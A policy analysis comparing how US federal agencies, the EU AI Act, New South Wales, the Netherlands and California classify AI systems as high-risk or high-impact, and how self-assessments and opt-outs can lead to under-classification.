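Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before. Valerie Wirtschafter counted 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3% of the total, in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). In 2024, the two older categories covered 351 uses, or 16.5%. Agencies labeled another 110 uses in the new inventory "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

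The Department of Homeland Security, which covers border control, immigration enforcement and airport security, uses the opt-out much more heavily. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) found 51 high-impact uses among those active in January 2026, 46 opt-outs and 108 uses rated not high-impact.

| | High-impact | Opted out | Opt-outs as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
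| All reporting agencies, 2025 inventory | 445 | 110 | 20% |
| Homeland Security, active uses, January 2026 | 51 | 46 | 47% |
| Health and Human Services, 2025 inventory | 2 | 13 | 87% |

The figures for Homeland Security and for all agencies are not fully comparable. The government-wide inventory includes retired uses, about 9% of the total, while the Homeland Security figures cover only active ones. The government-wide total also includes Homeland Security. If all 46 of its opt-outs and 51 high-impact uses are in that total, the other agencies together opted out about 14% of the time. Homeland Security's rate is higher partly because the list of presumed uses covers much of law enforcement, immigration and travel, so it includes many minor tools there that it would not cover at other agencies.

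FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rated only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, although health is one of the areas the definition names. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics, rated 59% of its uses as high-impact. It had 215 of the government's 445 high-impact uses, including a voice bot for its call centres, according to Government Executive (2026). The difference may mean that Veterans Affairs is over-cautious or that HHS is under-classifying its uses.

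In 2024 the health department rated four uses as rights- or safety-impacting, but none kept a high rating in 2025. One sorted a backlog of reports about the safety of migrant children released from the department's care and recommended which to handle first. The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry that mentions extracting data and checking forms for completeness, but not prioritising. The lower tier may be right if the department removed that function, but if it changed only the wording, this is gaming by description. Another of the four would use generative AI to do "the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays. The department rated it as not high-impact and did not treat it as a use presumed to be high-impact.

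These figures depend on what agencies report, which has often been incomplete. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 20 agencies' early inventories. Only five gave comprehensive information for every use, and two had listed uses they later decided were not AI. OMB has since clarified its instructions, but in 2026 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that the department had no formal process for keeping its inventory reliable and might be missing uses beyond the roughly 84 it had counted. The Department of Commerce left the high-impact category out of its 2025 inventory. Neither GAO nor the inspector general checked whether agencies had put the uses they listed in the right tier.

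### Homeland Security's reasons for opting out

The department was already opting out often under the 2024 rule, so the 2025 memo did not create the pattern. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) criticised the department for first classifying 33% of its uses as rights- or safety-impacting and then cutting the share to 20%. The 33% was the share that OMB's list presumed to be in that category, before the department judged individual cases. Of the 198 uses the department listed, including inactive ones, 66 fell under the presumption. It opted out 27 of these and kept the high rating for 39. The opt-outs made up 41% of the 66, not far below the 47% of January 2026.

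Hysen (2024), then Chief AI Officer at DHS, described in *AI at DHS* how the department made these decisions. Officials in each part of the department reviewed their uses with lawyers and subject experts. The department's information, privacy and civil rights offices checked the results, and Hysen made the final decision.

One opt-out was for software that checks whether an applicant's photo is good enough to print on a work permit. If it finds a problem, the applicant can upload another photo or ignore the warning, and the software doesn't affect whether the government grants the permit. The use was presumed high-impact because it involves biometrics and immigration services. Applying all seven safeguards to it would cost money and protect almost nobody. A list broad enough to cover dangerous uses will also cover harmless ones like this, so an opt-out does not by itself prove under-classification.

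Hysen's decision on surveillance towers along the border was more contentious. The AI in the towers distinguishes people from similarly shaped objects, and agents review each alert before acting. Hysen concluded that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision affecting anyone's rights. Hysen wrote that the rating would change if the AI predicted who belonged to a smuggling group, or if its alerts dispatched agents without human review. Because of public interest, Hysen told the border agency to apply the safeguards anyway.

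Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* replies that such a tower exists to start a chain of events that ends in people's detention. It also argues that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor, not the predominant one, and that people tend to defer to automated outputs even when they are supposed to check them. Its reading of "a principal basis" is fair, since "a" allows for several. But it doesn't settle how important a factor must be, and an alert that an agent can dismiss by looking at the picture is a weaker case for the high-impact label than a score that is hard to verify.

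Hysen did rate one such score, the Hurricane Score, as rights-impacting. It estimated how likely a migrant released from detention was to stop complying with monitoring, and officers used it as one factor among many. The resulting review found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not tested the score enough for bias. New tests found no bias by age, gender or nation of origin. With an opt-out, ICE would not have had to go through that review.

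In 2025 DHS used similar reasoning to classify a more sensitive tool, Palantir's ELITE, as not high-impact. ELITE uses language models to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants for officers looking for people to deport. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, ELITE's outputs "are limited to normalized address data", officers validate them before acting, and enforcement decisions rest on the full investigation. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, told FedScoop that the department's classifications were "jarring to see".

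The department's argument is sound if officers check each address against the original record, because a mistake then wastes only a few minutes of their time. If they do not, a wrong address could send armed officers to a stranger's home. The same inventory entry describes the outputs as "enriched leads", which suggests the tool does more than tidy up addresses. The entry gives no figure for how often officers reject or correct an address, which would be the best evidence on whether the opt-out is right.

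Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the principal-basis test is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question would be easier to answer and harder to game. But it would also cover search tools and document summarisers that officials use on almost every case, so agencies would have to apply the safeguards to many more harmless uses.

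### Changes around the April 2026 deadline

As the deadline for the safeguards arrived, several agencies changed the status of some AI uses so the safeguards no longer applied to them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Energy re-rated its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes plausibly seem to correct over-classification, although the timing also suited the agencies. Veterans Affairs moved four uses out of deployment, but also filled in the safeguard fields for the 90 that remained.

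Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new version with January's.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) rated its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool as high-impact in January. In July it opted the tool out of that category, gave no reason and erased its entries on safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said CBP had "done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it". The deletion may be innocent, since OMB's instructions require agencies to complete the safeguard fields only for fully deployed high-impact uses. The missing reason is harder to excuse, because the 2025 memo requires agencies to publish a justification for each opt-out unless law or policy prevents it. The department gave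 a justification when it opted out a visa database, which it described as an advanced search function.

ICE moved its licence plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to the pilot stage and deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress". The tool stayed in the high-impact tier, but small, short pilots are exempt from the safeguards. The rule allows this change if ICE cut the tool back to a limited trial, but if officers kept using it as before, the new label removed the safeguard requirements without reducing the risk. ICE gave no explanation, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

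Only one use moved up to high-impact. The Transportation Security Administration re-rated a screening tool called Answer Engine and described its safeguards, which Bowman took as a sign that reclassification can work. But the agency marked an appeal process as "not applicable", and Bowman objected that the tool could lead to somebody being detained or unable to travel.

Rating a use as high-impact does not guarantee that the required safeguards are in place. Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers identify people by their faces or fingerprints, has been in use since May 2025, and both CBP and ICE rate it as high-impact. In January 2026, ICE had not finished its impact assessment or set up an appeal process. Across the government, Wirtschafter found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

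### Disagreement between offices

Wirtschafter's report describes two Department of Justice offices that each listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has played a part in decisions about early release. One office rated it as high-impact and the other did not, so one of them is wrong unless they use it in very different ways.

Homeland Security's agencies also applied the test differently. ICE opted out any use whose output was not a "principal basis" for a decision. CBP rated such uses as high-impact while noting that the output was not the "sole basis". Wirtschafter thinks security considerations may explain some of this variation, and differing readings of the guidelines probably explain some too. If ICE's reading is the narrower one, it could account for some of the department's opt-outs without any intent to avoid the safeguards.

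Wirtschafter also matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those with a high rating in 2024, 175 kept it and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Only eight uses gained a high rating. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

Agencies' ratings may have drifted downward because they wanted to avoid the safeguards, because they had been over-cautious in 2024, or because they took the new wording as permission to rate fewer uses as high-impact. Having outsiders re-rate a random sample without seeing the original ratings would help to tell these explanations apart, but the memo does not provide for this.

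## The EU AI Act: providers who exempt themselves from the high-risk category

The EU's AI Act, like the American memo, lists sensitive uses of AI and lets an organisation argue that its own system does not belong in the high tier. In Europe, that organisation is the provider, the company or public body that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider rates its product before the first sale, and many customers may then use it, whereas an American agency rates its own use of a tool.

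The rules for listed uses do not apply until 2 December 2027, so there is no record of self-exemptions yet. The evidence consists of the law, draft guidelines on how to read it, and a few studies in which people tried to classify systems in advance.

### Which systems Article 6 puts in the high tier

Article 6 makes an AI system high-risk in two situations. In the first, the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety check under other EU law. In the second, the system's intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Providers can exempt themselves only in the second situation.

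Annex III names particular uses, so a system can operate in one of these areas without being listed. The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 distinguish, for instance, between the following:

| Area | Listed | Not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Judging whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit | Telling staff which office should handle an application |
| Policing | Assessing whether a particular person will reoffend | An accounting firm's search for money laundering to meet its own legal duties |
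| Migration | Assessing the risk posed by people who want to enter | Verifying travel documents |
| Work | Selecting job applicants | Telling couriers which districts will be busy, with no penalty for ignoring the tip |

Whether a use is listed depends only on the system's intended purpose. Having a human make the final decision does not affect the listing, since the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. The weight given to the AI's output, which is the subject of the American "principal basis" test, matters only once the provider claims an exemption.

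A provider who concludes that its system is not listed does not have to file anything under Article 6. A provider who accepts that the system is listed but claims an exemption must write an assessment and register the system. Very similar tools can be treated differently. In the draft, a tool that decides which official should handle a benefit application is unlisted, while a tool that translates the application is listed but exempt. A provider who wants to avoid attention therefore does better to argue that its system is not listed. As with Canada's scope rules, outsiders will find a mistake in that conclusion harder to discover.

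### The four conditions

Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The provider has to show that the system is intended to do one of four things:

- (a) perform a narrow procedural task;
- (b) improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
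- (c) detect patterns in past decisions or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- (d) perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

Narrow procedural tasks include finding duplicates and turning free text into structured data. The European Commission excludes tasks that involve value judgements. Sorting the pages of a visa application into fixed folders for identity documents, itineraries and translations counts as a narrow procedural task, unless the software also ranks the pages or marks some as less useful.

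Condition (b) covers a writing assistant that tidies up a manager's finished promotion report. The manager must reach a conclusion first, and the software may refine that conclusion but not replace it with a materially different one.

Condition (c) allows the AI a larger role. A system can compare a teacher's marks with that teacher's earlier marks and flag anomalies, and a person may then change the result. But the system may not infer criteria from the earlier decisions and use them to propose a new decision. The reviewer must also consider everything the original assessor considered, not just the anomaly.

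Condition (d) depends mainly on how close the output comes to a judgement on the individual case. A tool that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions is preparatory, so it is exempt. A chatbot that answers the officer's legal questions about one claimant's eligibility is high-risk, even though the officer makes the decision. If the chatbot only looks up facts such as the claimant's age, it is exempt.

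On the Commission's reading, a system that meets one condition needs no separate risk assessment, "despite the fact that certain risks might remain". The conditions are quicker for providers to apply and easier for authorities to check than an open question about risk, but a system can meet one and still be dangerous. The draft tries to limit this by telling providers to read the conditions narrowly and to keep in mind whether the output materially influences the decision. This requires some of the judgement that the conditions would otherwise have avoided.

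The draft is lenient about summaries. It exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for an officer deciding on healthcare benefits, as long as the officer must review the relevant information in the reports. If the summary leaves out a diagnosis and the officer does not go back to the report, a sick person may lose the benefit. Canadian immigration lawyers made a similar complaint about officers who relied on Chinook's condensed files. How carefully officers read depends partly on their workload, and a provider can hardly know that workload when it assesses its product before the first sale.

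### No exemption for profiling

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Under the definition the Act takes from EU data protection law, profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, finances, reliability or behaviour. Using people's data to predict who is likely to commit fraud is profiling, but sorting them by age or height may not be.

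The rule protects staff as well as applicants. In one of the European Commission's examples, software looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions, a task that could meet condition (c). But the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so the provider cannot claim the exemption.

This exclusion removes many of the arguments that American agencies use to opt out. Homeland Security's Hurricane Score, which predicted whether a released migrant would stop complying with monitoring, would almost certainly count as profiling in the EU, so its provider could not avoid the high-risk category by arguing that officers treated the score as one factor among many.

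### One benefit tool, four descriptions

Suppose a company sells software that reads applications for sickness benefit and sorts them into queues. The same model could do any of the jobs below, and the software's risk tier depends on which job the company says it is for.

| Stated purpose | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send each application to the office responsible | Not listed | The tool does not evaluate eligibility |
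| Find incomplete forms and return them to applicants | Listed but exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Rank applications by how likely the applicant is to qualify | High-risk | The ranking affects who gets the benefit and when |
| Flag possible fraud for an officer to investigate | High-risk | A flag can lead to delay, scrutiny or refusal |

The draft's example of incomplete forms concerns visas, but the reasoning applies equally to benefits. The other three results follow its examples on benefits.

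A vague description can hide the difference between the first row and the last. "Routes applications to the right team" could describe a tool that separates housing claims from sickness claims, or one that sends ordinary claims to one team and suspicious claims to another, and so evaluates claimants. The Act makes this harder to hide by defining the intended purpose through sales materials, instructions and technical documentation together. If a company promises in its brochure that the tool will catch doubtful claims early, it cannot rely on the word "routes" in its manual.

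The company might instead split the product, selling one module that extracts data from the forms and another that ranks the applicants. Under the European Commission's draft, modules whose joint output materially influences individual decisions count as a single system, so the extraction module loses its exemption too. The rule also covers AI agents that work together. An extraction tool can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and its output is not used in the ranking.

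Customers can also change a system's purpose. A benefits agency might buy the form-checker and adapt it to rank claimants. The European Commission notes that whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's duties. The agency would then have to classify the system again. If it didn't, the EU database would still describe a harmless form-checker.

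### The written assessment and the fine

Before putting an exempted system on the market, the provider must document the system's intended purpose, why its use is listed as high-risk, which condition for exemption it meets and why it does not profile anyone. National authorities can ask for this document at any time, but nobody outside the company has to approve it before the system goes on the market.

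The exemption also relieves customers of their duties. From December 2027, certain users of listed high-risk systems will have to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before deploying them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. A benefits agency that buys a tool its supplier has exempted will not have to do the assessment. The Commission's draft encourages buyers to look up the exemption in the EU database, but does not require them to.

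Market surveillance authorities may re-examine a provider's classification, order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and demand other corrective action. They may also fine a provider who misclassified a system to circumvent the rules. The European Commission mentions no fine for an honest mistake.

This distinction is fair to honest providers, but it weakens the deterrent. In the model from the first section, the break-even chance of detection was 20% for a provider who must carry out the duties after being caught. Suppose the provider can pass off a deliberate choice as an honest mistake, so that the penalty shrinks from 2,000,000 to 100,000 in legal fees and disruption. With the duties still costing 500,000, the break-even chance rises to 500,000/600,000, or 83%, so the authority would have to catch more than four in five cheats to deter them. The written assessment helps because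 it records what the provider claimed at the time. If it describes the system as a form-checker while a sales pitch promotes it for fraud detection, the mismatch would be good evidence of intent.

### The dispute over registration

The 2024 text of the Act required providers to register exempted systems in the EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop this duty as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to make the Act simpler and cheaper to follow. Providers would still have had to document their assessment and show it to authorities on request.

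An authority can ask for an assessment only if it knows the system exists. Without registration, it would have to rely on complaints, news reports and its own market research to find exempted systems. The argument for dropping registration is that these systems are supposed to be low-risk, and a company that sells software for finding duplicate documents should not have to fill in a form. This assumes that providers have applied the exemption correctly.

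Parliament and the member states' governments, acting through the Council, kept the registration duty. Parliament adopted the amended text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 followed on 8 July. The compromise reduces the information providers must enter, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Article 6(4) still requires a provider who claims the exemption to register the system, as shown in the marked-up text of the law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

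An authority with a list of exempted systems can blindly re-rate a random sample of them, a check that the American memo lacks. The sample would miss systems that providers wrongly regard as outside the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the results could still influence the law. The Commission must delete any of the four conditions for exemption if solid evidence shows that keeping it would weaken protection of people's health, safety or rights. It may also add conditions if similar evidence shows that some listed systems are harmless.

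The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Evidence on older systems may take even longer to appear. According to the European Commission's draft, many systems already on the market come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

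### Doubtful cases and the missing final guidelines

The Act required the Commission to publish its guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft did not appear until May. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, by the compliance commentator Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not seem to have adopted it by late November. Its *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), which reports on a meeting of national officials on 18 November about putting the Act into practice, mentions no final guidelines. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Secure Privacy nevertheless expects authorities to start from the guidelines, so a provider who departs from them will need well-documented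 reasons.

Under the European Commission's draft, a general-purpose assistant's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if its materials present it as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude those uses. A provider can avoid this by describing the product narrowly, but the limits must be concrete and consistent across the contract, the manual and the advertising. The provider may also have to prove that the narrow description is accurate. For example, a provider whose credit-scoring tool is meant only for non-essential products, such as premium credit cards or holiday loans, must demonstrate this to the authority to stay out of the high-risk category.

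Providers who are still unsure may ask the AI Act Service Desk, a Commission help service, or a market surveillance authority. They don't have to, and a provider who expects an unwelcome answer has a reason not to. As written, the exemption resembles a rule-out standard because the provider must be able to demonstrate that the system meets a condition, but nobody tests that demonstration unless an authority asks to see it.

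### How often the tier is unclear

In 2023 appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies under a draft of the Act. It placed 18% in the high-risk tier and 42% in a lower one, and could not classify the remaining 40%. The high-risk share of its sample could therefore have been between 18% and 58%. Even 18% is above the 5% to 15% the Commission had expected, although the sample was not representative of all AI systems.

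The appliedAI Institute's later study of start-ups, described in the first section, left only 11% of cases open. This does not show that the final text is much clearer than the draft, because the second study covered different products and based its labels on votes by language models. A majority vote can produce a label even for a case on which lawyers would disagree.

Neither these two studies nor the one by Schnitzer and colleagues measures how consistently people apply the four conditions. The Commission's examples would make a good test because many come in pairs that differ by one detail, such as the chatbot that answers legal questions and the one that looks up facts. Researchers could remove the answers, give the descriptions to compliance staff who have not read the draft, and count how often the staff agree with one another and with the Commission. If they did this before the rules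 apply in December 2027, the Commission could still rewrite the examples that confuse people.

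## Outside checks on public self-assessments: New South Wales, the Netherlands, California and New York City

Nobody yet knows how well European providers will apply their exemption, but outsiders have examined some self-assessments in four places. New South Wales sends its riskiest government systems to an expert committee. The Dutch national auditor surveyed central government about its AI. In California, journalists and researchers challenged a state inventory that listed no high-risk systems. In New York City, state auditors re-examined companies that a city department had already reviewed.

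### New South Wales: a committee for the highest ratings

Agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales assess their AI systems with a questionnaire called the AI Assessment Framework. The current version generates both the risk level and the required follow-up from the agency's answers, according to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*. An agency therefore cannot decide for itself that no follow-up is needed. If the risk level is high or critical, the agency must submit the system to the AI Review Committee.

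The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* says the state's redesigned form replaces "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" and cuts the time an assessment takes from days to less than 30 minutes. It gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services. The form rates the chatbot as high-risk because it could collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive. The agency must then carry out privacy, security and legal reviews and refer the chatbot to the committee.

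Automatic scoring stops an agency from overruling the result, but the agency still supplies the answers. A team that describes the chatbot as a guide to government websites, without mentioning that it also helps with applications, may get a lower rating. Half an hour is also little time to find out how a system will affect the people who use it.

The conditions for referral have changed several times. When the state introduced the framework, agencies had to refer projects whose remaining risks, after safeguards, were "midrange or higher", as iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime* reported. Australian Government Architecture's *NSW artificial intelligence assessment framework* describes a narrower requirement, covering only risks that remain high or greater after all safeguards. If an agency rated a system as high-risk but expected staff training and human checks to reduce the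 risk to midrange, the original rule would have sent the system to the committee. The later wording would not, because it relies on the agency's own judgment that its safeguards will work.

Judging by the chatbot example, the redesigned form seems to have closed this gap. The rating in that example depends on what the system could do, and the rating then determines the safeguards. Canada's questionnaire still lets planned safeguards lower the score.

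Under an earlier update, announced in NSW Government's *New AI framework upholds safe use of transformative technology*, higher-risk AI projects went to the committee if they cost more than A$5 million. A cheap system can do as much harm as an expensive one, and the committee's current referral rule mentions only the risk level. The original framework also exempted widely available commercial products and systems that the agency did not customise. Read literally, this exempted a standard product for ranking job applicants, whatever the agency used it for.

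Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* lists 12 members. The chair is Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and most of the others come from universities, business and research organisations. Two are senior state officials, one of them an assistant police commissioner. An agency cannot pick a sympathetic reviewer from this list, whereas a Canadian department chooses its own peer reviewers. But the agency keeps full authority to go ahead whatever the committee advises.

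The committee also sees only systems that have already received a high rating, so it never sees one that the form wrongly placed in a low tier. It can tell an agency that a rating is too high or that its safeguards are too weak. Digital NSW's page about the committee doesn't list the number of referrals or how often agencies followed its advice. Very few referrals would be a warning sign, because any chatbot that helps with applications in the state is supposed to qualify.

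The Australian federal government has its own AI impact assessment tool, from its Digital Transformation Agency. Staff first rate a set of risks by likelihood and severity. If every rating is low, an official in their own agency can approve the use without a full assessment. Any medium or high rating leads to further questions on matters such as fairness, privacy and reliability. The federal tool relies more on the assessor's judgement than the New South Wales form does, because staff choose the ratings themselves. If every other risk is rated low, a team that is unsure whether the last one is low or medium can avoid the full assessment by choosing low.

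### The Netherlands: an auditor's survey of 433 systems

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examines how the Dutch central government spends money and carries out policy. In 2024 it asked 70 government organisations to list their AI systems and estimate each system's tier under the EU AI Act. All of them replied, and the Court published the results in *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024).

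The organisations listed 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were experiments and 141 had ended. The status of the other five was unknown. The Court looked more closely at the 287 systems that were in use or were experiments.

| | Systems | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| **Had the organisation assessed the risks?** | | |
| Yes | 132 | 46% |
| No | 81 | 28% |
| Unknown | 74 | 26% |
| **Which tier did the organisation expect?** | | |
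| Minimal risk | 155 | 54% |
| Limited risk | 60 | 21% |
| High risk | 30 | 10% |
| Unknown | 42 | 15% |

The Court reported in its summary that organisations had made no risk assessment for more than half of their systems, but that figure includes 74 systems for which the organisation did not know whether one had been made, as well as the 81 without one. The 132 systems reported as assessed had been examined in very uneven depth. Central government had no standard method, so organisations counted full human rights assessments, privacy checks, quick scans and in some cases a business case as risk assessments. Most had assessed privacy, which may not show that a model picks the wrong people for inspection.

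Some organisations had postponed the assessment because an experiment was still at an early stage and they did not yet know what data it would use. Others thought they did not need one because the system used only public information or no personal data. The first reason is reasonable for a laboratory trial, but the second is weaker, since a system that uses only public records can still direct inspectors to the wrong businesses. A third of the systems that organisations themselves rated as high-risk had no assessment.

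The Netherlands Court of Audit warned that organisations had an incentive to give their systems low risk ratings to avoid the Act's strict requirements. "One problem is that the government itself must assess the risks," its vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, said in *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024). He called for some form of oversight so that parliament could be confident about the safeguards.

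This warning is based on how the rules work, and the Court did not report any organisation that had deliberately rated a system low. An organisation that develops a system itself takes on most of the Act's duties, so it has the most to gain from a low rating. Yet the Court's figures show that organisations rated 17 of their 115 in-house systems (15%) as high-risk, compared with 13 of the other 172 (8%), which is the opposite of what the incentive alone would produce. However, in-house systems may be used for riskier tasks, and in 2024 the high-risk duties were still years away.

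The survey offers better evidence of confusion. Three organisations put their fingerprint-comparison systems in different tiers, one in minimal, one in limited and one in high. The Court noted that they might use the systems for different purposes, which can justify different tiers under the Act. But another organisation had sorted its systems by how advanced they were. According to the English version that van Noordt (2024) presented for the Court, it had put "relatively simple AI" and AI without external impact in the minimal tier, and advanced image and text processing in the limited tier. Under the Act, even a very simple model can be high-risk if it decides who gets a benefit. The organisation expected to change some of these ratings when it classified the systems properly.

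The Court did not check whether the lists were complete or the ratings correct. Later corrections suggest that the counts were uncertain too. In Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), the government's answers to the lower house of parliament, the junior minister for digitalisation reported that the employee insurance agency had since removed three of the ten systems on its list. All three were AI features that the agency had switched off in common office software. Most of the agriculture ministry's "experiments" were explorations that it had not put into practice.

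Members of parliament also asked how the government would prevent departments from rating systems too low. The junior minister replied that each organisation was responsible for its own classification and could get help from guides, webinars, a working group and a consultation hour. Supervisors would eventually check compliance with the Act, but the government did not expect the law giving them their powers to pass by August 2025. The survey therefore did not lead directly to anyone re-rating the 287 systems.

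It did add to the pressure for publication. Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5%, were in the government's public Algorithm Register. That was the share of all systems, including experiments that organisations did not have to register, though some senators later quoted it as the share of high-risk systems in questions published by the Eerste Kamer. Departments promised to register at least their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. In August 2025 the government told the upper house that it was considering whether to make registration compulsory (Eerste Kamer, 2025).

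Among the first results from this exercise, the education ministry told the Tweede Kamer that it had found no high-risk systems so far, although some of its divisions had not finished looking. The tax authority reported no high-risk systems and 84 in the next category down, according to a ministry letter reproduced on berthub.eu. These answers may be correct, since many tax algorithms fall outside the Act's high-risk list. But the promise to register high-risk systems by a fixed date applies only to systems that the department itself has placed in that tier.

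### California: from no high-risk systems to six

California's Assembly Bill 302, a 2023 law, requires the state's technology department to inventory high-risk automated decision systems every year. The law defines these as systems that "assist or replace human discretionary decisions" with a legal or similarly significant effect, including decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. It covers state agencies and the California State University, but not the courts, the University of California or local government.

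For its first inventory, the California Department of Technology asked 204 agencies and received 198 replies. None reported a high-risk system, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

Reporters quickly found reasons to doubt this. CalMatters (2025), a news organisation that covers state government, pointed out that the corrections department used COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners on their needs and risk of reoffending. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, had used Thomson Reuters software to score claims for fraud. Around the end of 2020, the department stopped payments on 1.1 million claims flagged as suspicious. More than 600,000 workers with legitimate claims went weeks without money before their accounts were unfrozen, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2022), which advises the state legislature.

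The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters that it was up to agencies to interpret the law and that the technology department knew only what they reported. The employment department would not say whether it still used the fraud software, saying the information could help criminals. Legislative staff had estimated that assessing the risks of the state's consequential algorithms would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with an inventory that lists no systems.

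Two researchers, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, requested the data behind the inventory. As they describe in CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), they received a single spreadsheet with a column headed "Is ADS used" and the word "no" next to each agency. The spreadsheet included no reasoning, so if an agency had misread the definition, a reviewer could not find and correct the mistake.

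The law names six areas of decision, but the word "including" makes them examples rather than a complete list. In the California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the first example of a high-risk system is one that recommends whether to approve benefits. The same guidance tells agencies that need help interpreting the law to ask their own lawyers. The employment department could still have misread the list as complete and concluded that its software was outside the definition, because unemployment benefits are not among the six areas. The corrections department had less room for doubt, because criminal justice is on the list.

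The next inventory appeared in June 2026. The technology department surveyed 182 agencies, fewer than before mainly because the state university replied once instead of campus by campus. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six high-risk systems in use:

| System | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Scores prisoners' needs and recommends rehabilitation programmes |
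| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Predicts felony arrests after release; the top score bars people from a community re-entry programme |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommends penalties for parole violations and whether to end parole |
| Proctorio | State university | Flags possible cheating in online exams |
| Turnitin AI detector | State university | Estimates whether a student used AI to write an assignment |
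| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment | Sorts unemployment claims by fraud risk |

It also lists an image analyser for cannabis packaging that was still in development and an abandoned trial of a language model for reviewing job applications.

KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, so the department gave opposite answers about the same tool, under the same definition, in consecutive inventories. This reversal is clearer evidence of under-classification than anything in the Dutch survey, because a change in the system or the law cannot explain it. It does not show whether the original answer was a mistake or an attempt to avoid attention.

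KPBS reports that the technology department attributed the higher count to more thorough checks, including meetings with agencies. But the inventory describes meetings only with agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. The department could use those meetings to confirm or remove entries, but not to find systems that agencies had left out. It did let agencies add systems after the first deadline, and a year of bad publicity may have encouraged them to do so.

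The meetings led six agencies to withdraw seven of the 15 systems that agencies had reported at some stage. Most of the withdrawals look right. One was a camera system with its automated features switched off, another was a cybersecurity tool, and two produced traffic research. The department of rehabilitation's "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" is harder to judge from its name and a short statement that it only compiles data. In all seven justifications, the agency claimed that the system does not materially affect anyone and produces no simplified output that assists a decision.

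The technology department agreed with every withdrawal. It questioned high ratings but not "no" answers, so its corrections could only be downward. Questioning a random sample of the agencies that reported nothing would have made the check fairer.

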